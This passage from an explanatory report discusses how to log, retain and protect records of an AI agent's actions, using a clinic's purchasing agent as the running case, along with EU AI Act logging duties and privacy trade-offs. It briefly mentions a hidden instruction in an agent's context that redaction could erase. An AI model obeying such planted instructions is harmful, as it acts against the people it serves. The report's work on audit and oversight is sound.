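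A log of additions is more fragile, because one missing or damaged entry prevents every later context from being rebuilt exactly. The clinic can limit the damage by also saving a full context every 20 steps. If it also stores a hash of every context, a reviewer can check that a rebuilt context is correct. The 200 hashes take up less than 7 kilobytes.

| What the clinic saves | One run | 250 runs |
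|---|---|---|
| Full context at every step | 167 MB | 42 GB |
| First context and additions | 1.6 MB | 0.4 GB |
| Additions, plus a full context every 20 steps | 11 MB | 2.7 GB |

All of these would fit on an ordinary laptop. Screenshots take more room than text. One half-megabyte screenshot at each step would add 100 megabytes per run, or 25 gigabytes over 250 runs. When the scaffold compacts a conversation, it should save both the new summary and the text it replaces.

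Recording needn't slow an agent much. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a tool some of them had built, which checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes 1–30 seconds to reply. Aegis recorded which agent made each call, but not the full chain of people and agents who had delegated the task.

### Keeping more before costly actions

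Some evidence is too bulky or too sensitive to keep for every step. While the agent is only looking things up, recording what each step adds to the context may be enough. Just before the agent places an order, deletes data or sends an email, the scaffold could also save the full context, a snapshot of the files and the current permissions.

But much of the evidence behind an order arrives before the agent tries to place it. The clinic's agent opened A's page at 10:05, nine minutes before it ordered. If the recorder began saving server responses only at 10:14, it would miss A's. The recorder could instead keep full detail from every run for a week, then automatically discard it unless the run led to an important action, such as an order.

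If the clinic's recorder saved full detail only for orders above €1,000, it would miss two orders of €620 on the same day, so the limit should apply to the day's total. Even then, a mistaken decision not to buy would not trigger it. If the agent misread 8 filters as 80, the clinic would discover the mistake only when it ran out, perhaps weeks after the detail was gone. Keeping full detail from a random one in 20 of the runs that don't trigger the recorder would give the clinic some idea of how often this happens.

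### How long problems take to surface

A provider's default storage period can end before anyone notices a problem. Anthropic's default in 2025 was 30 days, though Ezell and colleagues noted that it kept data for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. That exception wouldn't have helped the clinic, because nobody questioned the order until May. Anthropic didn't find its own January security incident until August, when a log with a six-month limit would already have been gone.

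Suppose people discover half of the remaining problems every two months. Logs kept for one month would then still exist for about 29% of problems when they are discovered, compared with 88% for logs kept for six months and 98% for logs kept for a year. Nobody has good data on the true rate for agents, and published incidents probably make the delays look too short, because people are less likely to discover a problem once its records are gone.

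Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping records for a default period, which companies extend when an incident needs more investigation. They would allow longer storage from the start where mistakes are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent has access to a customer's accounts for online purchases. The clinic's agent has this kind of access, so keeping its purchase records until the year's accounts are closed would be a sensible minimum.

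An extension helps only if someone stops the deletion in time. After flight 1282, Alaska Airlines made dispatch, flight operations and maintenance staff, as well as the pilots, responsible for preserving the audio. The clinic could go further by automatically blocking deletion of an order's records when someone submits a complaints form about it.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets minimum logging duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education or access to essential services:

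| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months |
| 73 | Providers must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them |

*EU AI Act Article 12 Delay* (2026), an online guide, sorts the events to be logged under Article 12 into three kinds: those that point to risks or major modifications, those needed to monitor the system once it is on the market, and those needed to monitor its operation. Article 19 requires these logs to be kept for at least six months. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also requires the retention period to suit the system's purpose, and lets authorities demand access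 to the logs. Technical documentation must be kept for ten years after the system goes on the market.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Article 73 covers the same high-risk systems, so it will probably matter little before those dates. It gives providers less time to report the most serious incidents, such as ten days after a death. Providers must also notify the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

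An agent that only buys filters almost certainly isn't high-risk, so the clinic would have none of these duties. Even a company that has them could probably comply without keeping an agent's exact context, because Article 12 lists specific log fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data.

The European Union's amendment also lets the AI Office order some operators to keep data needed to check their compliance. This power mainly covers systems whose provider developed the underlying model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The AI Office can fine operators that disobey, but an order can't restore logs they have already deleted.

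Technical standards for logging are less settled. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on one for AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970. Many developers use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project with shared conventions for recording model calls. These conventions cover details such as the model's name and the number of tokens, but leave out the text of prompts and replies unless the developer chooses to include it. A clinic that kept the default could have a record of four model calls that doesn't show what the model read.

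### The case against keeping everything

A complete log contains information that the clinic may have good reason not to keep. If the same agent also reads the clinic's email, its contexts could contain patients' names and symptoms, passwords, staff messages and B's confidential prices. These would normally be in separate systems with separate access rules, but the log puts them in one place, where a single break-in could expose them all. A break-in would expose about 12 times as much if the clinic kept logs for a year rather than a month.

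The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Article 19 of the AI Act lets data protection law override its six-month minimum. Nian and colleagues argue that companies can record selectively, encrypt and redact, but concede that they haven't established which of these methods preserve enough detail for an audit.

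Some customers sign zero-retention agreements so that the provider keeps nothing. The clinic could sign one and still save every context on its own machine, but it would lose the provider's copy, which is the best check on whether the clinic has altered its own. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible under these agreements, and suggest that strict rules on who can sign them could reduce some kinds of incident, such as misuse.

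A court can also order a company to keep logs it had promised to delete, or to hand them over. In May 2025 a US judge in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted and that OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. The order didn't cover customers with zero-retention agreements, and OpenAI's general duty to preserve new data ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, though most of the people who wrote them had nothing to do with the dispute.

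### Encryption, redaction and sealed access

Destroying encryption keys can make deletion more reliable. The recorder encrypts each run with a separate key, and the clinic destroys that key when the storage period ends. This makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including those in old backups. The hash of the encrypted file can stay in the tamper-evident log, so the deletion doesn't break the chain. The method fails if someone has copied the key or saved a decrypted version, and a court could order the clinic to keep its keys. A reviewer who arrives after the key is destroyed also can't read the record.

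Redaction removes the sensitive parts and keeps the rest. The recorder could replace a patient's name with a placeholder and store a hash of the name combined with a random number, to prevent guessing. If someone later supplies the name and the random number, a reviewer can confirm that the recorder removed that name. But a redacted context isn't exactly what the model read, so a strict replay would stop at the first mismatch, and a resample might come out differently. The software could also remove the evidence that matters most, such as a hidden instruction that it mistakes for personal data because it contains an email address. It is better to keep passwords and card numbers out of the context altogether. The scaffold can insert them after the model has written the order.

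Sealed access suits material that is too sensitive to share freely but too useful to delete. US law bars the NTSB from releasing any cockpit audio. A committee that usually includes the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union listens to the recording and writes a transcript, and the public sees only the relevant parts. The clinic could store its encrypted logs while an outside auditor holds the keys, opens only the disputed runs and records each opening. This would prevent curious employees, and anyone who stole only the files, from reading the logs. A court could still order the clinic and the auditor to cooperate, and the clinic would have to trust the auditor not to lose the keys.

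The protection a log needs depends on what the agent reads. The filter purchase involved two suppliers' pages, a stock count and a spending limit, so the clinic could keep the full record for a year or more with little risk to anyone's privacy. A short storage period and sealed access would be better for an agent that reads patients' messages, even though the clinic would then be unable to resolve some later complaints. The clinic can keep the two kinds of record apart by using separate agents and giving the one that buys supplies no access to email.
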